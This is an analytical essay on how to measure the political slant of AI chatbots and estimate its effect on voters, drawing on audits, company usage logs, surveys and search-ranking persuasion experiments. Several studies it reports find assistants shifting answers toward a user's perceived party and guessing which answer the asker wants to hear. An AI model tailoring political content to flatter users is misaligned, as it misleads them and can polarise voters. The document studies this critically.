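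Another approach is to ask users to judge the slant. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans different models' anonymised answers to the same political questions and asked which way the answers leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments by 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, and saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. One answer they rated left-leaning, from an Alibaba model, argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

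Ratings measure whole answers as readers see them, and agreement across party lines is hard to attribute to partisanship. But the neutral point depends on the raters. Groseclose and Milyo cite James Hamilton's observation that people perceive more bias the further a source is from their own position, so a more conservative panel would put the neutral point further right. Ratings also miss whatever readers don't notice. Comparing answers side by side helps by revealing differences that a user who sees only one answer would miss.

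In 2026, the Washington Post tested whether chatbots' answers to political questions gave arguments from one side or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. But the Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, which left little room for a second argument. A critic who reran the test without the limit found that GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from about 80% to 62%, and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions. Some questions also offered a right-wing option that few conservatives support, such as conquering territory for its resources. Without those questions, GPT-5.5's share was 16% and Claude's was zero.

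The low figures can understate slant too. The critic also had AI judges look for any preference in the longer answers. They found at least some preference for the left in 73% of GPT-5.5's and about 30% of Claude's, though most of those GPT-5.5 answers gave the right's arguments serious attention. Counting one-sided answers overstates slant when answers are very short. In long answers, it misses differences of emphasis, which is where a slight slant would appear.

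The methods can also give different results for the same company. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test in 2025, yet the raters that year saw models from its developer, xAI, as the second most left-leaning. They saw DeepSeek's models as roughly neutral, but a later DeepSeek model gave the second most left-only answers in the Post's test. Changes between versions may explain part of these differences, but a slant figure is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

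### Slant that depends on who is asking

Most of these tests use a model that has no information about the user. To find out what real users see, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested ChatGPT through people's own accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterms, they recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each account. Some were about Senate candidates' positions, the administration's record or local election news. Others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most.

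The extension sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even when the setting stays the same. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers had used memory. To estimate the effect of memory, the researchers took the average gap between answers with and without memory and subtracted the average gap between answers in the same setting. For example, if answers in the same setting differed by 0.6 points on average and answers across settings by 0.7, the effect would be 0.1 points.

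By this measure, memory changed the slant of answers by 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and the change was largest for questions about news. Answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party, which was statistically significant at the 5% level. The judges found that only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers recommended voting for a particular candidate, both with memory on. Answers with and without memory did not differ substantially in tone or cited sources, so the researchers attribute the slant to what the answers emphasised. The two minimum-wage answers also differed in emphasis.

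Some individual answers changed far more than the average. The judges rated ChatGPT's advice to a Republican in Ohio worried about the price of medicines at −1.5 without memory and at 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating went from 0 to −3, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate.

The researchers call the analysis preliminary, and the true effect could be larger or smaller. Even with memory off, a chatbot can often see a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison may understate how much answers depend on the user. The AI judges could also introduce error. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.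 If a judge rated every answer half a point too far left, the error would cancel in the Princeton comparison of answers with and without memory, but it would distort any claim about whether ChatGPT leans left overall. Errors from recognising one side better than the other would not cancel as completely.

The 0.10 SD also cannot be used directly as an effect on voters in the chain of estimates, because the standard deviation is that of slant among answers, not of opinion among people.

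An assistant's answers can shift much more when users state their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the most partisan questions, adding a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to the Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93%. On their main measure of distance between answers, the rightward shift was eight times the leftward one.

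The paper attributes the asymmetry to the models' default assumption that the asker wants a left-leaning answer. When asked who was probably asking the questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. The data also fit a simpler explanation for part of the asymmetry, which is that a model that already gives mostly Democratic answers has little room to move further left. Under either explanation, a questionnaire score partly reflects the model's assumption about who is asking.

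People also reveal their politics through the words they use. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models about ten political topics in matched versions, such as one with "undocumented migrants" and one with "illegal immigrants". The wording alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed ones. Across all ten models, answers to the two wordings differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The gap was 1.14 points for questions with a built-in political assumption, such as that immigration strains public services, though some of that may reflect agreement with the assumption rather than a different view on policy.

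Assistants differ in how far they adapt to a user's politics. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk before asking about a topic, across 7,500 conversations with six assistants. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with every kind of user, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else, but it did not move towards their views. Grok sided with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. An earlier version of Grok had sided with both groups, and Timoneda notes that a single bias score would not have shown this change because the average position stayed flat. An audit that discards refusals would also hide much of the difference between Claude and GPT.

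Slant that follows the user can polarise voters and still cancel out in the average. Let d be the default slant, with Republican-leaning slant positive, and let m be the amount by which answers move towards each user's party. Then

average slant received = d + m × (Republican share of users − Democratic share of users)

If an assistant has as many Democratic as Republican users, the second term is zero for any m, but the two groups receive answers that differ by 2m. With the Princeton audit's m of 0.10 SD, that difference is 0.20 SD. If one party uses the assistant more, the second term is no longer zero. With 60% Democrats and 40% Republicans, it is 0.10 × (0.4 − 0.6), or −0.02 SD, a small lean towards the Democrats even if the default slant is zero.

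The shifts also don't cancel out if the assistant adapts more to one side. If it moved as unevenly as the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, an equal mix of partisans would receive answers further right, on average, than the default prompt produces. The left lean that audits usually report would then be larger than the one users encounter. But few people state their party in a prompt, so the real correction is probably much smaller than the experiment implies.

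### Weighting slant by real questions

Test designers tend to choose divisive topics, because slant is easiest to see there. Real users may ask about other things, and Anthropic's account of the midterms suggests that they mainly want practical information. The relevant average therefore weights the slant on each kind of question by how often people ask it:

average slant = sum over kinds of question of (share of questions × slant of the answers)

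In the invented example below, negative numbers favour the Democrats on the same scale from −3 to +3.

| Kind of question | Slant of answers | Share of test questions | Share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive national issues | −1.2 | 50% | 15% |
| Candidates' positions | −0.4 | 30% | 25% |
| Local races and ballot measures | −0.2 | 10% | 20% |
| How and where to vote | 0 | 10% | 40% |

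The average slant is −0.74 with the test's weights but −0.18 − 0.10 − 0.04 + 0 = −0.32 with the real weights, less than half as large, although the answers are identical.

The average must also cover the same questions that the analyst counts as exposures. They might reasonably exclude questions about how and where to vote, because the answers are not politically relevant. The average over the remaining 60% of questions is then −0.53, compared with −0.32 over all questions. Both give a total of −32 per 100 questions asked (60 × −0.53 or 100 × −0.32), but multiplying −0.53 by all 100 would overstate the total by two thirds.

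The average must also account for refusals. If the assistant declined half of the questions on divisive issues, at the same rate for all users, that row would contribute −0.09 instead of −0.18 and the average would be −0.23. If it declined some users more often than others, as Claude did on abortion in Timoneda's experiment, the analyst would need separate rows for each group of users. Separate rows would also be needed if the assistant adapted its answers to the user, especially if Democrats and Republicans asked about different things.

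### Balanced answers and accurate answers

All of these measures treat some midpoint between the parties as neutral, which may not match the evidence. Groseclose and Milyo acknowledge that their definition of bias "has nothing to do with the honesty or accuracy of the news outlet", and they suggest that readers who dislike the word substitute "slant". They imagine that most of the facts about free trade are favourable but liberals and moderates in Congress are convinced that it is harmful. By their measure, a journalist would then have to report more of its disadvantages to count as unbiased. They also note that a newspaper with equal numbers of good and bad stories about the economy is fair only if the economy is average.

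Assistants face the same conflict. If nine out of ten good studies find that a policy works, an answer that gives equal space to both sides misrepresents the research, while one that follows the research favours the party that supports the policy. The Decoder points out that some of the right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflicted with scientific consensus. Hall told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that what is factually correct may not seem neutral to them. A midpoint between the parties is easier to defend in the many disputes that are largely about values, such as the one over the death penalty. Five of the six assistants in Timoneda's experiment appear to make a similar distinction, since they held the same position for every user on climate change and Nazism, whether or not they did so on abortion.

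A political midpoint also moves. Nyhan observes that under Groseclose and Milyo's method, the media would have to change whom they cite after every major congressional election to stay unbiased. An assistant's measured slant could likewise change overnight even if its answers stayed the same.

An analyst can calculate the slant from more than one zero point. Suppose an assistant's answers average −0.3 on the seven-point scale, and a panel of experts judges that answers in proportion to the evidence would average −0.2. The slant is then −0.3 relative to the midpoint between the parties and −0.1 relative to the evidence. If influence is proportional to slant, the estimated effect on voters is three times as large when measured from the midpoint, and two thirds of that larger effect would come from giving people accurate information that happens to favour one side.

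## Counting how often voters meet the slant

A slant can affect only the people who receive slanted answers, so an analyst has to estimate how many voters ask an assistant about politics and how often. AI companies can count political conversations in their logs of what users typed, and pollsters can ask people what they use assistants for. Users ask how to vote in about one Claude conversation in 10,000, while one survey found that 40% of US adults have used AI for election information. Much of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of conversations and the second is a share of people.

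### What company logs show

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week in autumn, before the election. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic found that on Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting.

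The election share rose about tenfold, while other political conversations stayed at around 5% of the total. Some of the Election Day conversations probably came too late to affect a vote, since people may have asked about the election after voting or while following the results.

Free Systems found a much lower political share, about half a percent, in data from April and May 2026. Politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. The analysis used Anthropic's Economic Index, a public dataset that classifies each conversation by its main topic and has separate topics for geopolitics and news. A student's essay on the minimum wage might count as homework there, but it would be included in the 5.75%, which covers any conversation that touches on policy. The broader category also includes people following the news, researching public policy or navigating government services. The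 half a percent is close to the 0.51% for elections only by coincidence, since the two categories and periods differ.

Only 3% of the political conversations in the Free Systems analysis ended in advice or a recommendation. Nearly half produced an explanation, and more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary. Political conversations were 0.5% of the total, so advice made up about 0.015% of all conversations, close to Anthropic's figure of 0.01% for requests about how to vote. If Claude has a slant, most users who encounter it will do so in an explanation of a policy or a candidate's record, and very few in an endorsement.

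The spring data also allow an estimate of how much an election increases political use. Free Systems used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in states with May primaries and subtracts the change over the same period in states with later ones. It estimated that the primaries raised the political share by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, but only eight had enough political conversations for Anthropic to publish figures for both months.

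With only eight states, a chance fluctuation could look like an effect. Free Systems therefore ran the same calculation for 210 topics, and only two rose more than politics did. If the primaries had no effect, politics would rank in the top three about 1.4% of the time. Conversations about geopolitics, personal finance and news showed no similar rise.

Free Systems then forecast that politics would make up about 0.7% of conversations around the November election, based on the increase in Oregon, where primary turnout was unusually high. Anthropic's Election Day figures are far higher, though they cover a single day and use broader categories. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reported lower figures, with election-related activity making up under 0.5% of use across its products and rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential election.

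All of these figures come from Anthropic, whose assistant, Claude, is used by a small share of the public. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 44% said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude. If ChatGPT's users ask about politics more often than Claude's do, Anthropic's percentages will understate exposure across the country. The logs can also leave out some kinds of use. When Anthropic gave outside researchers access to a similar analysis in 2026, the samples came only from its consumer plans, not from business customers.

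### What people tell pollsters

Surveys can cover every assistant at once, but their results depend heavily on the question. The Center for Information Technology Policy says that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election-related information, "depending on how you ask". The lower figure comes from Pew, and the higher one from the National Conference on Citizenship, a US civic organisation, and the Carter Center, which monitors elections.

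Pew asked only whether people were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections, and it asked in mid-October, before the Election Day surge. Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that Pew surveyed 5,273 adults, with a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. Sampling error therefore cannot explain the gap between 8% and 40%.

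Broader questions give higher figures. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April survey of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, which leaves about 44% who may do so at least occasionally. Someone who once asked a chatbot what a tariff is could be counted in that 44% but not in Pew's 8%.

| Source | What people reported | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
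| Van Green | Using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Pew Research Center | Ever using chatbots to get news | 13% |
| National Conference on Citizenship and Carter Center | Having used AI for election-related information | 40% |
| Verasight | Using chatbots to inform themselves about politics, at least occasionally | about 44% |
| Pew Research Center | Ever reading AI summaries above search results | 60% |

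The 40% is hard to reconcile with Pew's figures if it refers only to chatbots. About half of adults use chatbots, so 40% of adults would be about four fifths of chatbot users, but Pew found that 15% of chatbot users were looking for election information. People may have counted AI summaries in search results, or questions they asked during earlier elections. The 8% is a better basis for estimating how assistants affected the 2026 vote, though it is probably somewhat low because it misses people who first asked in the last three weeks.

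The choice greatly affects how much the slant must sway each voter it reaches. In the earlier example of a million voters, a slant that reached 8% of them would have to raise each one's chance of choosing the trailing candidate by about 3.1 percentage points to move 2,500 votes. If it reached 40%, about 0.6 points would be enough.

### From conversations to voters

A share of conversations is not a share of users. If 100 people each have 50 conversations in a month and 25 of those 5,000 conversations are about the election, the election share is 0.5%. But 25 people may have asked once each, or five people may have asked five times each. In general,

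share of users who ask = conversations per user × political share of conversations / political conversations per person who asks

Pew Research Center asked chatbot users how often they use one. Estimating the first term requires assuming roughly how many conversations a week each answer represents. Suppose "almost constantly" (8% of users) means 70 conversations a week, "several times a day" (25%) means 21, "about once a day" (16%) means 7, "several times a week" (20%) means 3 and "less often" (31%) means one every two weeks. The average is then about 13 a week. Halving or doubling the guess for the heaviest users changes the average to 10 or 18.

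At 13 conversations a week, the average user has 52 in four weeks. If 0.51% of them are about elections, 100 users have about 27 election conversations in that time. Pew found that 15% of chatbot users sought election information, so those 15 users would average about 1.8 election conversations each. That is plausible, so the 0.51% from the logs and the 15% from the survey can both be right.

Requests for advice are harder to reconcile. Of the people who used chatbots for election information, 40% (6% of all chatbot users) told Pew they wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. But if 0.01% of conversations include a request for advice on how to vote, then even over eight weeks, at 104 conversations per user, at most about 1% of users asked. Pew's wording is broader, since someone could ask which issues to compare without asking which candidate to choose. ChatGPT users may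 also ask for advice more often than Claude users.

Under the assumptions behind the weekly counts, the third of users who turn to chatbots several times a day or more produce about 85% of all conversations, while the 31% in the lightest group produce about 1%. Logs therefore mainly describe heavy users, many of whom may be using chatbots for work. Someone who opens an assistant twice in October, once for a recipe and once for help with a ballot, barely affects the share of a company's conversations that are political, but their vote counts as much as a heavy user's.

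The same method gives a rough count of exposures over a campaign. The table below covers the last eight weeks, at an assumed 13 conversations a week per user, with Claude's shares applied to all chatbots. It uses the Election Day shares for the last day and the autumn shares for every other day. Because 49% of adults use chatbots, the count per adult is about half the count per user.

| | Elections or voting | Politics broadly |
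|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations before Election Day | 0.51% | 5.75% |
| Share on Election Day | 5% | 10% |
| Conversations per chatbot user over eight weeks | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| Conversations per adult over eight weeks | 0.3 | 3.0 |

If Pew's 8% account for all of the 0.3 election conversations per adult, each of those people has about four. The true number is probably higher, because interest must have grown during October, not only on the final day.

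The broad category gives ten times as many conversations, and neither column is obviously right. The broad category includes conversations about immigration policy, which could change a vote without mentioning an election, but also conversations about renewing a passport, which could not change a vote.

A single conversation may also contain several exposures, or none to the contest being studied. The Los Angeles voter who photographed a ballot received answers about dozens of races at once. Four conversations about a long ballot might include only one answer about the Senate race, so estimating the effect on a single contest requires counting exposures to that contest.

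The last step is to convert the share of adults into a share of voters. Free Systems expected 40% to 45% of adults to vote in November. If people who ask chatbots about the election vote at the same rate as everyone else, they make up 8% of voters. If all of them vote, they make up 18% to 20%. The article *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* puts the share of voters who would seek information from chatbots at 15%, between these two estimates.

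### AI summaries in search results

Many people see AI-written political information without opening an assistant, because search engines now place AI summaries above their links. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults see them at least sometimes. The Center for Information Technology Policy cites a figure of 65% from a Pew report published in October 2025. Browsing data in Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* show that most respondents visited a search page with an AI summary within a single month.

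More adults ever read the summaries (60%) than ever use a chatbot (49%). The summary percentages cover every subject, including recipes and football scores, so they shouldn't be compared with the 8% who ask chatbots about the election. None of these surveys measured how many political summaries people read.

Search summaries need their own chain of estimates, separate from the one for chatbot conversations. Their slant may differ from that of chatbot answers, and a reader who glances at a summary while looking for a link may respond less than someone who asks a chatbot a question and follows it up. The counterfactual also differs, because without the summary the reader would have seen an ordinary page of results. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people who saw a summary clicked on links to other websites less often than people who did not. Summaries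 may therefore replace some of the sources that could have offset their slant.

### Which voters ask

According to Fingerlakes1.com's account of the Pew survey, 11% of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. Among these users, 76% were looking for candidates' positions and 71% were checking something they had heard elsewhere. Both of these percentages have a margin of error of 5.7 points, because only 427 respondents were using chatbots for election information.

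*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes voters who would consult chatbots as disproportionately young and Black, Hispanic or Asian, and notes that some of these groups have been among the most persuadable in recent elections. It also reports that the groups who use AI more are more likely to trust it. If the voters who consult chatbots are easier to sway than average, multiplying average exposure by average persuadability would understate the effect. But a group that is persuadable on average can still contain many committed voters, and those may be the ones who ask. Younger adults also tend to vote less in midterms, which reduces the effect on the election result.

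Voters who ask chatbots about politics may be either hard or easy to persuade. People who follow politics closely have more questions, but someone who asks a chatbot to check an opponent's claim is unlikely to switch sides. Undecided voters may be easier to persuade. A reader commenting on the Free Systems analysis argues that people ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer may affect them more than it would if a researcher showed it to them unprompted. None of the usage data distinguishes committed from undecided voters, so an analyst would need to ask people how firmly they had made up their minds before consulting an assistant.

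More voters are undecided in low-profile contests, and Anthropic found that requests for help with a choice were much more common in judicial races and ballot measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that even David Rand, an expert on AI persuasion, used an AI assistant to help him choose school board candidates. He uploaded an hour-long video of a candidate forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. He then checked his choices with friends who were more involved in local politics, which many voters could not do.

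Suppose 80,000 of a million voters ask an AI assistant about both a Senate race and a judicial race. If 5% of them are undecided on the Senate race and 60% on the judicial race, 4,000 undecided voters encounter the slant in the first and 48,000 in the second. If the slant makes them five percentage points more likely to vote for one candidate in each race, it shifts 200 votes in the first and 2,400 in the second. As in this invented example, the same exposure could be negligible at the top of a ballot and decisive further down.

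### Whether exposure matters more than persuasiveness

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research on digital persuasion should focus more on how many people see a message. That research has mostly measured how strongly a message affects the people who see it. Total impact depends on both, but audience size varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message with a huge audience will therefore usually have more impact than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

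A slight slant could matter more than a chatbot built to persuade if it reaches many more voters. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves its users by 12 percentage points, as instructed models did in the largest experiment on AI persuasion, but reaches only one voter in a thousand. It would shift the electorate by 0.012 points. A default slant that moves people by half a point but reaches 8% of voters would shift it by 0.04 points, more than three times as much.

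The argument is weaker for comparisons between assistants, because their slant can differ as much as their exposure. ChatGPT has about seven times as many US users as Claude, but in the Washington Post's test of very short answers, GPT-5.5 gave one-sided answers more than ten times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two assistants may also lean in opposite directions, in which case a larger audience for one of them can change the direction of the total effect as well as its size.

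Exposure varies more between messages than any other factor, but the effect of each slanted answer is more uncertain and matters more to the estimate. The counts above put exposure at between 0.3 and 3 conversations per adult, a tenfold range that better logs and surveys could narrow. The effect of one slightly slanted answer could be close to zero, and if it is, no amount of exposure will produce a large shift. Exposure still limits how large the shift can be. If a slant reaches 8% of voters and moves each of them by no more than 12 points in total, it cannot shift the whole electorate by more than about one point.

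## What biased search rankings did in experiments

The effect of a single slanted answer is the most uncertain term in the chain, and experiments on search rankings were an early attempt to measure something similar. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. In all five, people who searched for information about candidates moved towards whichever one the top results favoured. The size of the shift depended heavily on how well they already knew the candidates.

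### The five experiments

Epstein and Robertson ran three of the experiments in San Diego, with 102 eligible voters in each. The topic was Australia's 2010 election, in which Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott competed to be prime minister. Because the election was foreign, participants were likely to start out undecided. Their average familiarity with the candidates was 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Participants read short biographies of both candidates, rated them and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which listed 30 real search results, six to a page, linking to real web pages. Afterwards they answered the same questions again. Everyone got the same 30 results, but in different orders. One group's list ran from the page most favourable to Gillard to the one most favourable to Abbott. Another group saw the reverse, and a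 control group saw an order that favoured neither.

The order of search results matters because few people read far down the list. Epstein and Robertson cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks in which 32.5% went to the first result and 91.5% to the first page. Participants in their own experiments clicked in much the same way, so most of what they read favoured one side even though the full list was balanced.

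In the first experiment, a quarter of those who saw a biased ranking noticed the bias. The researchers then tried to mask it by moving one opposing result onto the first page. 15% noticed the bias when that result was in fourth place, and nobody did when it was in third. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers wanted to avoid prompting people. They asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them, and counted those whose comments mentioned bias.

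The researchers repeated the third-place version online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. The last experiment, during India's 2014 parliamentary election, included 2,150 undecided voters who had not yet voted. Each ranking favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no neutral group. These participants knew the candidates well, with an average familiarity of about 8 out of 10.

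| Experiment | Participants | Vote manipulation power | Rise in support for favoured candidate | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 102 | 48.4% | 22.1 points | 25% |
| San Diego, opposing result in fourth place | 102 | 63.3% | 27.9 points | 15% |
| San Diego, opposing result in third place | 102 | 36.7% | 16.2 points | 0% |
| US online, opposing result in third place | 2,100 | 37.1% | 18.6 points | 8.6% |
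| India, 2014 election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 points | 0.5% |

### What "vote manipulation power" measures

Epstein and Robertson summarise each result as vote manipulation power (VMP). If x people in the biased groups would vote for the favoured candidate before the search and x′ would do so afterwards, then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

The VMP is a relative change. If a candidate's supporters rise from 50 to 68 in a group of 100, the VMP is 18/50, or 36%, although support has risen by 18 percentage points. In the US online experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people in the biased groups chose the favoured candidate before searching and 961 afterwards. The increase of 260 people gives a VMP of 37.1% (260/701) and a rise in support of 18.6 percentage points (260/1,400). The percentage points in the table come from the paper's vote counts in the same way.

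The VMP also leaves out the control group, whose support for Gillard rose by 6.3 points in the online experiment even though its rankings were unbiased. Comparing the groups after the search avoids this problem. Gillard had 69.9% support among people whose rankings favoured her, 53.9% in the control group and 32.6% among people whose rankings favoured Abbott. The bias therefore moved support by 16.0 points towards Gillard and 21.3 points towards Abbott. The average is again 18.6 points, which supports the large online result.

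In a race that starts level, the VMP is twice the change in percentage points if there are two candidates, and about three times the change if there are three. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, argues that the measure greatly exaggerates the effect, and puts the shift in India at 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate. Epstein and Robertson define the VMP as an increase in supporters, but later in the paper they call it "the proportion of those undecided voters who can be swayed". In a two-candidate race, that description overstates the number of people who changed their minds by a factor of about two.

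The most widely quoted figures are even higher. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in Epstein's series, still describes the 2015 study as showing that biased results can shift "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". Zweig traces the 20% to the Indian experiment, where the VMP rose from 10.6% to 19.8% after the researchers removed 56 people who had abandoned the favoured candidate. Epstein and Robertson reason that a search engine could identify such people and not show them biased rankings. But the researchers identified these people only by how their preferences changed, and removing everyone who moved away from the favoured candidate is bound to enlarge the effect. The 80% is the VMP for moderate Republicans in the US online experiment. As Zweig points out, anyone who examines enough subgroups will find an extreme one by chance.

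The VMP is not comparable with the estimated effect of Fox News, although Epstein and Robertson also describe the Fox News effect as small compared with theirs. The Fox News estimate covers all votes in a town, including those of people who never watched the channel, while the VMP is a relative change among people who had all just used a biased search engine.

### The formula for a winning margin

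To estimate which elections a biased ranking could decide, Epstein and Robertson propose the formula

W = i × u × VMP

W is the largest winning margin that the ranking could overturn in a two-candidate race, i is the share of voters with internet access, and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. In the paper's example, 80% of voters have internet access, 10% of these are undecided and the VMP is 25%, so W is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2%.

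In an electorate of a million, this means 80,000 undecided voters online. If they would otherwise split evenly, a VMP of 25% raises the favoured candidate's supporters from 40,000 to 50,000 and leaves the opponent with 30,000. Each of the 10,000 people who switch changes the margin by two votes, so the favoured candidate leads this group by 20,000. That is 2% of the electorate, enough to cancel an opponent's lead of the same size among everyone else.

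Zweig objects that the VMP has no place in this formula, because it combines shifts towards opposing candidates, while a real manipulation would favour only one. This objection seems mistaken for a two-candidate race that starts level, since the VMP and the resulting margin are both twice the favoured candidate's gain in points. The objection is stronger for three candidates, where a gain of 3.6 points, as in India, can change the margin over any one rival by at most 7.2 points, well below the VMP of 10.6%.

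A more serious problem is that the formula assumes every undecided voter with internet access looks up the candidates and sees the biased ranking. If only a quarter of them did, the margin in the example would fall from 2% to 0.5%. The example also uses a VMP of 25%, more than twice what the researchers found in the only experiment on a current election.

### A replication with warnings

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in 39 countries, though 85.9% were in the United States. The topic was the 2015 British election, in the last days before the vote, and the rankings favoured either David Cameron or Ed Miliband. The VMP was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the earlier online experiment.

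Two further versions warned participants about the bias. A banner naming the favoured candidate reduced the VMP to 22.1%, and adding a label beside each result to show which candidate it favoured reduced it to 13.8%. If support started level, the shift towards the favoured candidate was about 20 points without a warning, 11 with the banner and 7 with both the banner and the labels.

The researchers report that only alternating the results, so that pages for one candidate followed pages for the other, removed the effect completely. The alternating list was the neutral control condition, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. It does show that the order of the pages caused the shift, since the same 30 pages had no such effect when alternated.

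Among people given no warning, the few who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not, with VMPs of 67.9% and 36.8%. Epstein's explanation is that people learn to trust the order of results, even when it looks one-sided, because search engines usually put the right answer to a simple factual question at the top. Noticing the bias was not randomly assigned, however, so a simpler explanation is possible. People who read the most one-sided pages may have been both more likely to notice the bias and easier to convince by the end.

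The effect is not limited to elections. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* closely replicates the procedure on other topics and lists many full or partial replications. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) randomly used either the most biased or the most balanced order for lists of up to ten results. The bias predicted changes in opinion only when participants clicked through to the articles, so a one-sided list may have little effect on people who only glance at it.

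### Single answers instead of rankings

An assistant usually gives one answer, not a list of links. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on single answers, with 1,736 US participants and again using Australian elections. Of the search experiments, these are the closest to using an assistant, although the researchers wrote the answers themselves, without a language model.

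Two of the experiments placed an answer box above the search results. When the results already favoured the same candidate, adding the box raised the VMP only from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the results alternated between the candidates, a biased box alone produced a VMP of 38.6%. The box contained blunt statements such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate". Participants' ratings of how much they liked or trusted the candidates did not significantly favour the one in the box. Some may simply have followed the recommendation, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

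The remaining experiment, with 1,138 people, simulated Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Participants chose questions from a list of ten about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the main candidates in 2019, and heard spoken answers. If they asked who wanted a stronger relationship with the United States, the voice named the favoured candidate and said that the opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. The group whose answers favoured the other candidate heard the same answer with the names swapped. Some groups heard one answer that went against the favoured candidate, to hide the bias.

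| Answers heard | VMP | Shift on an 11-point voting scale | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 43.8% | 0.42 SD | 4.9% |
| Four, all for the same candidate | 59.5% | 0.93 SD | 23.5% |
| Four, one of them for the opponent | 59.2% | 0.52 SD | 5.1% |
| Six, all for the same candidate | 65.8% | 1.04 SD | 40.7% |
| Six, one of them for the opponent | 50.0% | 0.79 SD | 7.1% |

Going from one answer to six raised the VMP by only half, another reason to doubt that each exposure adds as much as the one before.

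The masked groups give a rare clue to what a weaker slant would do. With four answers, replacing one with an answer for the opponent halved the imbalance, from 4–0 to 3–1, and the shift on the voting scale fell by 44%. With six answers, the same replacement cut the imbalance by a third, and the shift fell by 24%. The shift therefore fell roughly in proportion to the imbalance, or slightly less. The VMP was less consistent, hardly changing with four answers and falling by about a quarter with six. Both patterns are uncertain because the biased part of each group had only about 150 people.

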